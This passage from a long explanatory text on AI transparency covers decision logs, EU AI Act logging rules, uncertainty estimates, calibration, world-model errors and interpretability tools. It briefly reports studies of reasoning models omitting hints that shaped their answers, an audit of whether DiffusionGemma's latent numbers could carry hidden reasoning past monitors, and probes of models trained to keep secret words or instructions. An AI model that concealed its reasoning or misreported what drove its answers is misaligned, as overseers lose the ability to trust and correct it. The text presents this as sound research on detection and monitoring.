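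Decisions can distort outcomes as well as hide them. In their 2026 study of the second version of Epic's model, Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to place those orders, which would make the alert look correct. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the new version's accuracy, though the rate of sepsis did not change significantly after hospitals introduced the model. Early treatment can also prevent the predicted harm, which makes a good warning look like a false alarm. Similarly, if a robot avoids a route because its world model predicts a fall, its log will not show whether it would have fallen.

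### From a record to an explanation

If the software works properly, a log entry is faithful in the narrow sense that it correctly records the score this version of the model gave for this input. But the entry does not show why the model gave that score, and different rules could have produced the same log, as with the two X-ray classifiers.

Investigators can learn more by querying the model again with inputs they choose. For the applicant who scored 0.31 against a threshold of 0.30, an auditor might resubmit the application with debts of 11,000 instead of 12,000 and get a score of 0.28. With everything else unchanged, the lower debt would have changed the model's recommendation. Such a query is an intervention, and for some questions repeated interventions are an alternative to attribution. They only work if the auditor can still run the same version of the model with the same preprocessing.

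The result describes only the model, so it doesn't show that paying off 1,000 would make the applicant more likely to repay the loan. Changing one field can also miss indirect influences. Kusner and Loftus, for example, ask whether a visa algorithm would have granted a particular person a visa if that person had been Christian. An auditor could edit the religion field and see no change, but the algorithm might still disadvantage the same people by using country of origin, which is related to religion.

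Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can log that text like any other output. The log records exactly what the model wrote, but that text may leave out what drove the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) measured how often reasoning models acknowledged hints that the researchers had added to their questions. A language model used as a judge found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of cases, while a second automated method found one in 82.6%. The two methods disagreed most about hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user. Earlier work by Chen and colleagues had also found reasoning models failing to mention hints, but had not separated the reasoning from the final answer. *Lie to Me* did, and found that models sometimes acknowledged a hint in their reasoning but left it out of the answer. A developer who logs only answers would lose that evidence.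 Even with the full text, removing the hint and asking again is a better test of whether it mattered.

### Logging duties in EU law

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification and credit scoring, and AI in certain products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to monitoring the system once it is on the market, and to monitoring by the organisations that use it.

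Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. Deployers must also monitor the system and, if they have reason to think it presents a risk, suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

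None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, citing delays in preparing technical standards, among other reasons. Systems already on the market before those dates are generally exempt until their designs change significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also allows organisations to process sensitive personal data to detect bias in more circumstances than before, where strictly necessary. An audit like that of Obermeyer and colleagues depends on such data.

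The Act does not require all eight fields in the lender's log. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. These are the time of each use, the reference database, the inputs that led to a match and the people who verified the results. VDE, a German electrotechnical association, describes a draft European standard, EN 18229-1, that would add requirements for other systems. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can meet the recording duty as written and still be inadequate for human oversight, which Article 14 requires separately.

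The six-month minimum could also be too short for an audit of accuracy. Many borrowers default years after they receive a loan, and a lender that had already deleted the original scores could not compare them with the outcomes. Lenders may have to keep logs for longer because the retention period must suit the system's purpose, and financial institutions must in any case store the logs with the records that financial services law requires.

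## Uncertainty estimates

An uncertainty estimate accompanies a prediction and indicates how likely the prediction is to be wrong. It can be a number ("an 80% chance of repayment"), an interval ("repayment in 40 months, give or take 5") or a set. A lender can use it when deciding on a loan, years before anyone knows whether the prediction was right.

### Noise and ignorance

Researchers commonly distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in whatever the model is predicting, such as the roll of a die or a medical test that sometimes fails. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, for example when the training data includes few young patients. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) uses the usual criterion for separating them, which is that more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric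 uncertainty.

But the boundary depends on what someone can observe. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the roll of a fair die is pure chance to an ordinary observer but would be predictable to anyone who had measured every relevant physical quantity.

Definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a model that has narrowed the probability of an event to either 0% or 100%. The model's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum for researchers who define it as disagreement between the remaining possibilities, but close to its minimum for those who define it by how many possibilities remain.

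Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty can contradict the usual criterion, which is whether more data would reduce the uncertainty. To put Young's example in terms of hospitals, suppose that a single hidden coin toss decides every label at hospital B, while all the training data comes from hospital A, where the labels are unrelated to that toss. A million more records from A would not help the model predict labels at B, but one record from B would be enough to predict the rest. Young therefore distinguishes uncertainty that more of the same data can remove from uncertainty that only data from elsewhere can remove. A developer can't tell from a single epistemic score which data to collect.

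### How people estimate uncertainty

The simplest estimate for a classifier is its highest softmax probability, such as the 66.5% for a cat in the earlier example. It requires no extra computation, but the classifier can also assign a high probability to "cat" when shown a photograph of a bicycle. Developers often rescale these probabilities after training. For example, dividing the raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 by 2 lowers the cat's probability to about 51% and leaves the ranking unchanged. They choose the divisor that makes the probabilities best fit the outcomes on a separate set of examples.

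An ensemble is a group of models, often about five, that developers train on the same task from different random starting weights. They average the predictions and treat disagreement as a sign of ignorance, on the theory that the models will agree wherever the data left them no choice. A common formula is

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the members + disagreement between them

Here "uncertainty" means entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. If two models both give a patient a 50% chance of sepsis, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, and none of it comes from disagreement between the models. If one gives 0% and the other 100%, the average prediction is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it comes from disagreement.

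Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are much harder to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the cases in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

Models can also agree when epistemic uncertainty is substantial. Young demonstrated this by training groups of eight small networks on a noisy version of the two-hospital problem, in which the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 on a scale where a coin toss is 0.693. During training, disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 because the networks in each group converged on the same intermediate probability.

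Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, and developers normally disable it once training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same input perhaps 50 times with different units switched off, and measure the spread of the outputs. This avoids training extra models, but the spread depends partly on the share of units the developer switches off.

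Conformal prediction turns any model's outputs into sets of answers that contain the correct answer at a guaranteed minimum rate. For example, a developer could use 99 labelled pictures that the model was not trained on to build sets that contain the correct label at least 90% of the time.

1. For each picture, subtract the probability that the model gave to the correct label from 1. This is the picture's score.
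2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. With n pictures and a permitted error rate of α, the position in the list is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new picture, score every possible label in the same way and keep those at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.80, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 20%. For the picture with 66.5% for cat, 24.5% for dog and 9% for fox, the set contains cat and dog.

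The set contains the correct label with a probability of at least 1 − α. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the model, and even a network with random weights would satisfy it by producing very large sets. But it does assume that the 99 pictures and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from one source meet this condition, but pictures from a new camera may not. The guarantee also holds only on average. If 90% of patients are adults and the sets are right for 95% of them, the sets could be right for only 45% of the children and still reach 90% overall.

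Developers can ask a language model the same question several times, with its words sampled at random, and measure confidence as the share of answers that agree in meaning. If seven of ten answers name the same television station, the confidence is 0.7. Semantic entropy measures how widely such answers spread across different meanings. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which semantic entropy detected false answers better than raw token probabilities did. Users can also ask the model how confident it is, which requires no access to its probabilities, but the number it gives depends on how they word the request.

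### Calibration

A model is calibrated if it is right as often as its confidence implies. To check this, analysts sort predictions into groups of similar confidence, called bins, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighted by the size of each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

In this formula, n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at a confidence of 0.9, of which 80% are right, and 40 at a confidence of 0.6, of which 60% are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

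A low ECE can hide overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel out within a bin. The 40 predictions at 0.6 might consist of 20 predictions for adults, all correct, and 20 for children, of which only 4 were correct. The bin would still have an accuracy of 60%.

A model can be perfectly calibrated without using its input. In the audit of Epic's first sepsis model, a program that gave every patient the overall risk of 7% would have had a calibration error of zero, but a nurse could not have used it to decide whom to check first. Calibration differs from faithfulness because it measures how well predicted risks match actual outcomes, regardless of how the model produced them. Two calibrated models can also give the same patient different risks. For example, one might use only the patient's age group, where 10% develop sepsis, and the other only the ward, where 3% do.

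A nurse using a sepsis model needs it to discriminate, which means giving higher risks to patients who will develop sepsis than to those who won't. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reports that confidence signals for language models' factual answers typically have an AUC, a measure of discrimination, between 0.70 and 0.85. The paper simulates a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71 that answers 25% of questions wrongly. The model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5%.

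### Uncertainty as a form of transparency

Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) observe in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* that most transparency research has been about explanations. An explanation may not be enough to show whether a model is wrong or lacks the information needed for a task, so they propose uncertainty estimates as a complement.

Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a system that diagnoses breast cancer, where a missed cancer might be 100 times as harmful as a false alarm. If the probability of cancer is p, the expected harm is 100p for reporting "healthy" and 1 − p for reporting "cancer". The system should therefore report cancer whenever p exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. To apply this rule, a hospital needs probabilities it can trust, which a list of the features behind a diagnosis would not provide. Bhatt and colleagues treat good calibration as a precondition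 because badly calibrated estimates give people false information.

This is a good argument about reliability, but it doesn't extend to a model's reasons. The two X-ray classifiers described earlier have the same softmax confidence and calibration error on the hospital's stored films, and a reader couldn't tell from either figure that one classifier relies on the printed marker. Bhatt and colleagues don't claim otherwise, because they want uncertainty alongside explanation. They also suggest, more ambitiously, that developers could use high epistemic uncertainty to find groups missing from the training data, or to notice that the population has changed. This works only if the estimates rise when the data become unfamiliar.

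### When the data change

Ovadia and colleagues' 2019 paper, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, became a standard test of uncertainty estimates. Among other things, they distorted test images with increasing amounts of blur, noise and similar effects. Methods that were well calibrated on ordinary images were not always well calibrated on distorted ones. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the distortion grew, though ensembles generally held up best.

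*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) points out that the standard benchmarks change only the inputs. For example, blurring a picture of a dog doesn't change its correct label. Outside the laboratory, the relation between inputs and outcomes can also change, as when a floor becomes slippery and the same push sends a block further.

One study tested whether disagreement between models tracks prediction error, using a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block. It compared the disagreement between three versions of a world model with the actual error in the block's predicted position. Under normal conditions, disagreement ranked the one-step errors fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.56. On a slippery floor, the position error rose to 2.8 times its usual level while disagreement fell by 23%. An alarm based on disagreement that went off in 5% of normal runs went off in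 only 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did.

To find out why, Khan and Šiljak replaced the model's earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence of the block's motion. The prediction error on the slippery floor barely changed, so the predictors had been making almost no use of that motion. A slippery floor shows up in how the block moves, so three predictors that don't use motion would not be expected to disagree. The ensemble was small and much less trained than the published model it was based on, but the published model made no use of the motion either. A simpler measure, the gap between the model's latest prediction and the next real frame, did roughly double on the slippery floor, and anyone who keeps a prediction log can calculate it.

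### Errors over long trajectories

A world model that looks many steps ahead uses each prediction as the input for the next, so errors can build up. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) bounds this growth using two numbers. One is the error of a single step, ε, and the other is L, the most by which one step of the model can magnify a difference between two states. Adding up the new error from each step and the magnified errors from earlier steps gives

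error after H steps ≤ ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

With a one-step error of 1 centimetre and L = 1.2, the bound after ten steps is 26 centimetres. With L = 0.8, it is 4.5 centimetres, because each step shrinks the earlier errors. Models vary in practice too. In *SmallWorlds* (2025), the error of a model called MoSim was fairly low at first but then grew exponentially, while three other models deteriorated less. On a task with a spinning object, the errors fell, probably because the object came to rest.

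Ideally, the uncertainty estimate would grow with the error. In the block-pushing experiment, disagreement grew over 50 steps, but its rank correlation with the error fell from 0.56 at the first step to 0.22 by the fifteenth. A correlation that low makes disagreement a poor guide to which imagined plans a robot should distrust.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, found a different problem in the released world model of a four-legged robot. Over 100 steps, the disagreement between the model's five members had a very good rank correlation of 0.90 with the errors. But if the disagreement were well scaled, the errors would fall within one standard deviation of the prediction about 68% of the time, and they did so only 4.6% of the time. One cause was that the software gave every member the average of the five predictions at each step, which kept the members from drifting apart. When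 Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the figure rose to 33%.

Disagreement can also shrink while the error grows. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of world model used in Dreamer, a widely used system that learns by planning in latent states. When they started the model from unusual states, its predicted trajectories tended to return to situations common in training. The ensemble's predictions agreed in these situations, even though the real environment had reached different states. If the familiar situations were also highly rewarding, the model overestimated how well the agent would do. Part of the evidence comes from inspecting trajectory plots, and Khan and Šiljak did not see the effect in their own model.

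Some developers use larger ensembles. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses 100 members, on the grounds that five are too few for long predictions. More members may well improve the estimate if they have learned different things, but 100 members that all ignored the block's motion would still agree with one another when the floor is slippery.

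### Training a model to report its own ignorance

Running many models takes a lot of computation, so some developers train a single network to estimate the uncertainty in its predictions. The network outputs a distribution over possible probabilities rather than a single probability. If half of a coin's tosses land heads, the distribution should be spread widely around 50% after ten tosses and narrowly after 10,000. One popular version is called evidential deep learning.

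*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) proves that common training objectives do not reward a network for showing uncertainty about its predicted probabilities when it has seen little data. Suppose a network predicting a coin toss puts half its weight on a 30% chance of heads and half on 70%, and training penalises the average squared error. The penalty is (0.7² + 0.3²) / 2 = 0.29, whether the coin lands heads or tails. With all the weight on 50%, it would be 0.5² = 0.25. The network therefore gets a lower penalty by appearing certain of the 50% figure, however few tosses it has seen.

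Developers can add a penalty for narrow distributions, but its strength then largely determines how much ignorance the network's output indicates. Bengs and colleagues simulated a fair coin and measured the spread of the best-scoring distribution on a scale from 0 for certainty to about 10 for complete ignorance. With no penalty, the spread was 0 after only ten tosses. After 100,000 tosses, when almost no ignorance should remain, the spread was 1.6 with a weak penalty and 4.9 with a strong one.

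A model's ignorance is hard to estimate because training data contains outcomes but no correct answers about how ignorant the model should be. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, extend the analysis to other prediction tasks and conclude that the resulting measures are relative rather than absolute. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) accepts the criticism but cites the view that evidential learning can be a reasonable proxy for uncertainty if it is not treated as an exact measurement.

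Training a model to predict its own errors is easier because developers can observe the errors. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does this for a world model that generates videos of a robot arm. An added network estimates the probability that the error in each small part of a predicted frame is below a chosen threshold, and a heatmap shows the doubtful parts in red. When the model generated a green object that did not exist in the robot's gripper, the heatmap marked it. Across the test videos, however, confidence correlated only modestly with error, at −0.37 for one version and −0.17 for another.

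The theoretical guarantee of calibration covers only data like the training data. Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 real runs with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, objects or gripper attachments, and report that the estimates remained useful. They chose attachments too light to noticeably change how the robot moved, so these runs do not test the estimates under changed physics like the slippery floor.

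### What language models state about their confidence

People usually judge a language model's confidence by its wording. In 2024, Yona, Aharoni and Geva introduced a measure of how faithfully that wording reflects the model's confidence, and *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) also uses it. For each claim in an answer, the measure compares a score for the model's confidence with a score for decisiveness, which is how certain the claim sounds to a reader. Confidence is high if the model's other answers to the same question rarely contradict the claim.

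Suppose a model says "She was born in 1952", but six of ten further answers give a different year. Its confidence is 0.4, while the decisiveness of its wording is close to 1, a gap of about 0.6. "She may have been born in 1952, but I'm not sure" would match its confidence much better. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) explains a score based on the average gap over many claims, adjusted for how often a model is confident. The score is 1 if wording and confidence match perfectly and 0.5 if they are unrelated.

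*MetaFaith* (2025) found that models tended to answer decisively regardless of how consistent their answers were when a question was repeated. When asked to express uncertainty, they still sounded more confident than that consistency justified.

This test checks whether a model's stated confidence matches its behaviour. "I'm certain" is faithful if the model would give the same answer again, even if that answer is false. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and expect only better knowledge to remove them. They consider faithful wording achievable because the model doesn't have to distinguish truth from error, and such wording would at least warn users about answers that would change on a second attempt.

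The confidence levels that models state for their own answers have similar problems. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites results in which models with three to nine billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. Probes on the same models' activations separated right from wrong answers with an AUC between 0.6 and 0.8, while the stated numbers were close to chance. Small vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can have trouble giving a number at all. One of the two models in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) gave a readable number for only one of five pilot questions.

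A model's stated confidence may also measure something other than its chance of being right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), researchers asked models for their confidence and later let them either commit to an answer or abstain. In four ordinary models and four trained to reason at length, stated confidence predicted that choice substantially better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Calibrated token probabilities were more closely tied to correctness.

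*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that either stated confidence or token probability can look better for the same answers, depending on how researchers measure them. The comparison also depends on which internal signal they choose as the standard, since token probabilities, repeated answers and probes can all give different estimates.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) looked for a common source behind the stated confidence of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and a separate calibrated score. The researchers used the model's activations just before it answered multiple-choice questions to predict both measures. The activations predicted each measure well beyond what the other could explain, which suggests that both partly reflect a richer internal state. But those activations separated correct from incorrect answers with an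 AUC of only 0.59, so reporting that state more faithfully would not have made the model much better at flagging its mistakes.

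## Summaries of a model's latent state

A probe that estimates a model's confidence from its activations, as in the Gemma experiment, is one way to summarise a latent state. Summaries are needed because people can't read the state directly. In IRIS, one of the two world models that Zhang probed, each token has 256 numbers at each of ten layers, and large language models use thousands per layer. Any summary leaves out most of this information, and methods differ in what they leave out.

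| Summary | What people get | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional projection | A map with one dot per state | Most distances between states |
| Decoded image | A picture | Anything the decoder never learned to draw |
| Probe | An estimate of one chosen property | Every other property |
| Logit lens | A list of likely tokens | Anything that no single token expresses |
| Sparse autoencoder | A short list of active features | Whatever the features fail to reconstruct |
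| Activation oracle | An answer to a question | Whatever nobody asks about |
| Natural language autoencoder | A few short paragraphs | Details that don't help to rebuild the activation |

A summary can describe the state accurately and still give a false impression of the model, because the model may not use all the information in its state.

### Maps and pictures

t-SNE and UMAP draw each state as a dot on a flat map. t-SNE calculates how likely each state would be to pick each other state as a neighbour, with closer states more likely, and then moves the dots around until the map reproduces those probabilities as well as it can. UMAP works from a network that links each state to its nearest neighbours. Both methods keep neighbours together at the expense of larger distances.

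A flat map of a model's latent states unavoidably distorts some of the distances between them. Four points can all be one centimetre apart in space, as the corners of a triangular pyramid, but on paper only three can. With 256 numbers per state, 257 points can be equally far apart, and a flat map has to put some of them closer together than others. The sizes of clusters and the gaps between them therefore often mean little. t-SNE can split random noise into clusters if the analyst sets it to consider only a few neighbours per point. Before trusting a cluster, an analyst can check that its members are also close together in the original state and that the cluster still appears under other settings.

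Decoded images are easy to understand, but they can show details that the latent state doesn't contain. Suppose a world model's state records that a person is wearing a hat but not the hat's colour, and that half the hats in the training data were red and half blue. A decoder trained to minimise the average pixel error will produce a purplish blend, while one trained to produce realistic images will show a crisp red or blue hat. The crisp image looks more informative even though the hat's colour came from the decoder.

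The transition model can add detail too. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022), which introduced IRIS, shows four futures that the model generated from a single frame of the game *KungFuMaster*. The frame contained only the player, so it didn't determine which enemies would come next, and each future had different types and numbers of enemies. Someone who saw only one future might think the model had inferred which enemies were coming. Drawing several samples from the same state exposes details that vary, but not a default detail that the decoder adds every time.

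### Probes and control tasks

A linear probe multiplies each number in the state by a weight and adds up the results. To fit the weights, a researcher needs examples with known answers, such as game frames with the ball's true position. The usual score for a numerical property is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions only as good as always giving the average, and negative for worse predictions.

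Non-linear probes, usually small neural networks, can find properties that no weighted sum reveals. Suppose two numbers in a state have the same sign whenever a door is open and opposite signs whenever it is closed. No weighted sum of the two separates open from closed, but a small network can learn to compare the signs. However, the probe is then making the comparison, and the model may never make it itself.

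Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe can achieve by itself. For a probe that reads parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "cat" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe that gets 95% of the parts of speech and 90% of the random labels right has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence of how the model represents grammar. Hewitt and Liang found that probes with a hidden layer were hardly more accurate than linear ones on parts of speech but much better at memorising random labels.

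Control tasks don't test whether the model uses what the probe finds. A perfectly selective probe could still detect a property that the rest of the network doesn't use.

### Information that the model doesn't use

The state of a toy world model might consist of three numbers: a ball's position, speed and colour (1 for red, 0 for blue). The model predicts the next position by adding the speed to the position, so for the state (10, 2, 1) it predicts 12. A probe can read the colour perfectly from the state. If a researcher replaces the colour with 0.5 in every state, the probe can no longer tell red from blue, but the model still predicts 12 because it doesn't use the colour.

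In 2021, Elazar and colleagues turned this kind of removal into a general method called amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe on a language model's activations, erased the direction it relied on, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe could detect the property. They then ran the rest of the model and measured how its word predictions changed. Erasing any direction does some damage, so they compared the result with that of erasing the same number of random directions. How well a probe could detect a property was a poor guide to how much removing it changed the model's predictions.

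Removal can also mislead. Suppose that in the toy model's training data every red ball has speed 2 and every blue ball has speed 1. A probe can then infer the colour from the speed, so removing all information about colour also requires setting every speed to 1.5. The prediction for the state (10, 2, 1) falls from 12 to 11.5, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model uses colour. A researcher might also overlook a component that the model does use, because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes, a redundant pathway can compensate for its removal.

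Researchers can also push the state along the probe's direction and see how the output changes, but this has the same weakness as erasing a property. When colour and speed always go together, a linear probe with the usual penalty on large weights divides its weight equally between them. Pushing the state one unit along that direction raises the speed by about 0.71 and the predicted position from 12 to 12.71, even though the model doesn't use colour. To test whether it does, researchers would need data in which some red balls are slow.

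### The ball and the paddle in Breakout

Zhang studied IRIS and DIAMOND with both probes and interventions. Zhang collected 10,000 frames per game, took the true positions and scores from the Atari machine's memory, and fitted probes to each layer. These are the R² values for linear probes on Breakout, using each model's best layer.

| What the probe read | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
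|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS activations | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND activations | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| A network with random weights | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the game score are the least informative, because the models merely kept information that a linear probe can also read from the pixels. The result for the ball is more informative, since the pixel probe failed on it completely. But in IRIS, probing the tokeniser, which turns each frame into 16 tokens before any prediction, already gave an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position. The ten transformer layers that do the predicting raised this by only 0.02. Zhang suggests that these layers deal mainly with change over time, which a probe on single frames can't measure.

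The random network looks like a weak baseline, since it scored below zero even on the paddle, which can be read almost perfectly from the pixels. The study found that linear probes generally do nearly as well as non-linear ones, but in one of DIAMOND's later layers on Breakout, the linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position and the non-linear probe scored 0.91.

In the interventions, Zhang pushed the fifth-layer activations of IRIS along the probes' directions on Breakout. Larger pushes changed the predictions more, with correlations of about 0.97, and Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations. That may well be true, but the correlation is weak support for it, because a larger push in almost any direction that affects the output will change the output more. Zhang reports no comparison with random directions, and measured only how much the predictions changed,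 not whether the predicted ball moved the way the push implied. At the same strength, pushes along the paddle's direction had about 16 times the effect of pushes along the ball's. The study has no equivalent test for DIAMOND.

Zhang also examined the 40 attention heads in IRIS. Their attention was about as concentrated as an even spread over three to six positions, compared with about 17 for an even spread over all positions. Replacing tokens one at a time gave more direct evidence of which tokens the model used. Replacing the token that covers the score and some of the bricks had the largest effect, changing about half of the predicted tokens. Tokens ranked similarly whether they were replaced with zeros, average values or random tokens. The effect of replacing a token correlated moderately with the ball's location in Breakout (0.56) but only weakly in Pong (0.13).

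Researchers have usually had to rewrite such analyses for every new world model. WorldModelLens, inspection software from Challagundla and colleagues, reduces this work by giving each model the same four functions. These encode an observation, advance the state, supply a starting state and sample a latent state. A probe written for these functions should run on any supported model. The software can also replay a recorded trajectory with one activation altered to show how the predicted future changes. Challagundla and colleagues have demonstrated the full set of analyses only on I-JEPA.

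### Sparse autoencoders

Someone has to choose a probe's property in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of directions, often many thousands, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Training minimises

‖x − Wf‖² + λ‖f‖₁

Here x is the activation, W contains the directions, called features, and f contains the strength of each feature. The squared difference penalises poor reconstruction. The sum of the strengths, multiplied by a chosen number λ, penalises using many features at once, so most strengths end up at or near zero.

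A feature starts as an unlabelled direction. Usually a language model reads the passages in which the feature is most active and writes a description, such as "legal disclaimers". Researchers then test whether the description predicts where the feature will be active in new text.

Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family and on copies with random weights. The labels scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, so a good score on this test does not mean the model has learned anything.

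A likely reason is that text is already structured before a model processes it. Even a random network gives "bank" a different activation from "river", and a feature that responds to one word is easy to label. The features of trained models may still be meaningful, but anyone who attributes a feature to training has to compare the trained model with an untrained copy, as PhysSAE did for physics networks.

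### The logit lens and DiffusionGemma

A language model's last step multiplies the final activation by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that matrix to an activation from an earlier layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. After "The capital of France is", the list might show "Paris" several layers before the end. The lens needs no training, so it can't learn to add information that isn't in the activation. But its output can be misleading for layers that store information in a different format from the final layer, and a list of single tokens can't express a thought such as "the user's premise is wrong".

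The most thorough recent use of the lens is Google DeepMind's audit of DiffusionGemma, a language model that drafts a block of text at once and revises it over up to 48 steps. Between steps, the model passes on the current tokens and a list of numbers for each position. An ordinary language model passes only words from one step to the next, so researchers can read its intermediate reasoning, but much of DiffusionGemma's reasoning could take place in the numbers.

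To measure the risk, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* estimates the longest chain of computation between two points that people can read. If nobody can read the numbers, this chain has at most 608,016 operations, 28.6 times the figure for the comparable Gemma 4 model. If people can read them, it has at most 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure.

The researchers then tested whether the numbers could be reduced to words. At every step they used the logit lens to find the tokens with a probability above 3%, replaced the numbers with a version that preserved only those tokens' probabilities, and let the model continue. It scored as well as the unmodified model on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks. Keeping only the eight most likely tokens also worked. This is better evidence than a readable list of tokens would be, because the researchers removed the information the lens doesn't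 show and the model performed just as well.

The researchers also categorized the surviving tokens on 800 user prompts. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% were guesses at the final text, meaning they matched or resembled a token that ended up at that position or nearby. When the researchers kept the eight most likely tokens instead, many fit no category. These were probably noise, but the researchers couldn't rule out hidden reasoning.

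The process is hard to follow even when the snapshots are readable. In one test, the model had to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, giving the answer before the reasoning. At the fourth step its leading answer was 9. By the seventh, it had filled in the reasoning and then changed the answer to 8, which is correct. In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" wherever a term ended in the digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate later terms, and then replaced it, so someone reading only the finished text would have missed a step in the calculation.

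DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4 on tests of whether a monitor can infer facts about a model's reasoning from its written output. According to the audit, these results should not be extended to other models. DiffusionGemma computes the numbers it passes on as a weighted average of token vectors, which keeps them close to words by design. A model without that step could be much harder to interpret.

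### Turning activations into text

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of language models, called activation oracles, to answer questions about a model's latent state in ordinary language. They put a placeholder in the oracle's prompt, added the activation being studied to the oracle's own activation at that position, and asked a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" The roughly one million training examples covered questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the words just before or after the activation's position in the text.

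They then tried the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best rival technique that reads a model's internals. On models following secret instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%.

An oracle may answer correctly because the model represented the answer, or because the oracle recovered enough of the original text from the activation to work it out. The second explanation is a real possibility because oracles are trained to recover text. An oracle may also invent details suggested by the wording of the question. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) recommends oracles for complex open-ended questions, such as why a model backtracked, but acknowledges clear limitations.

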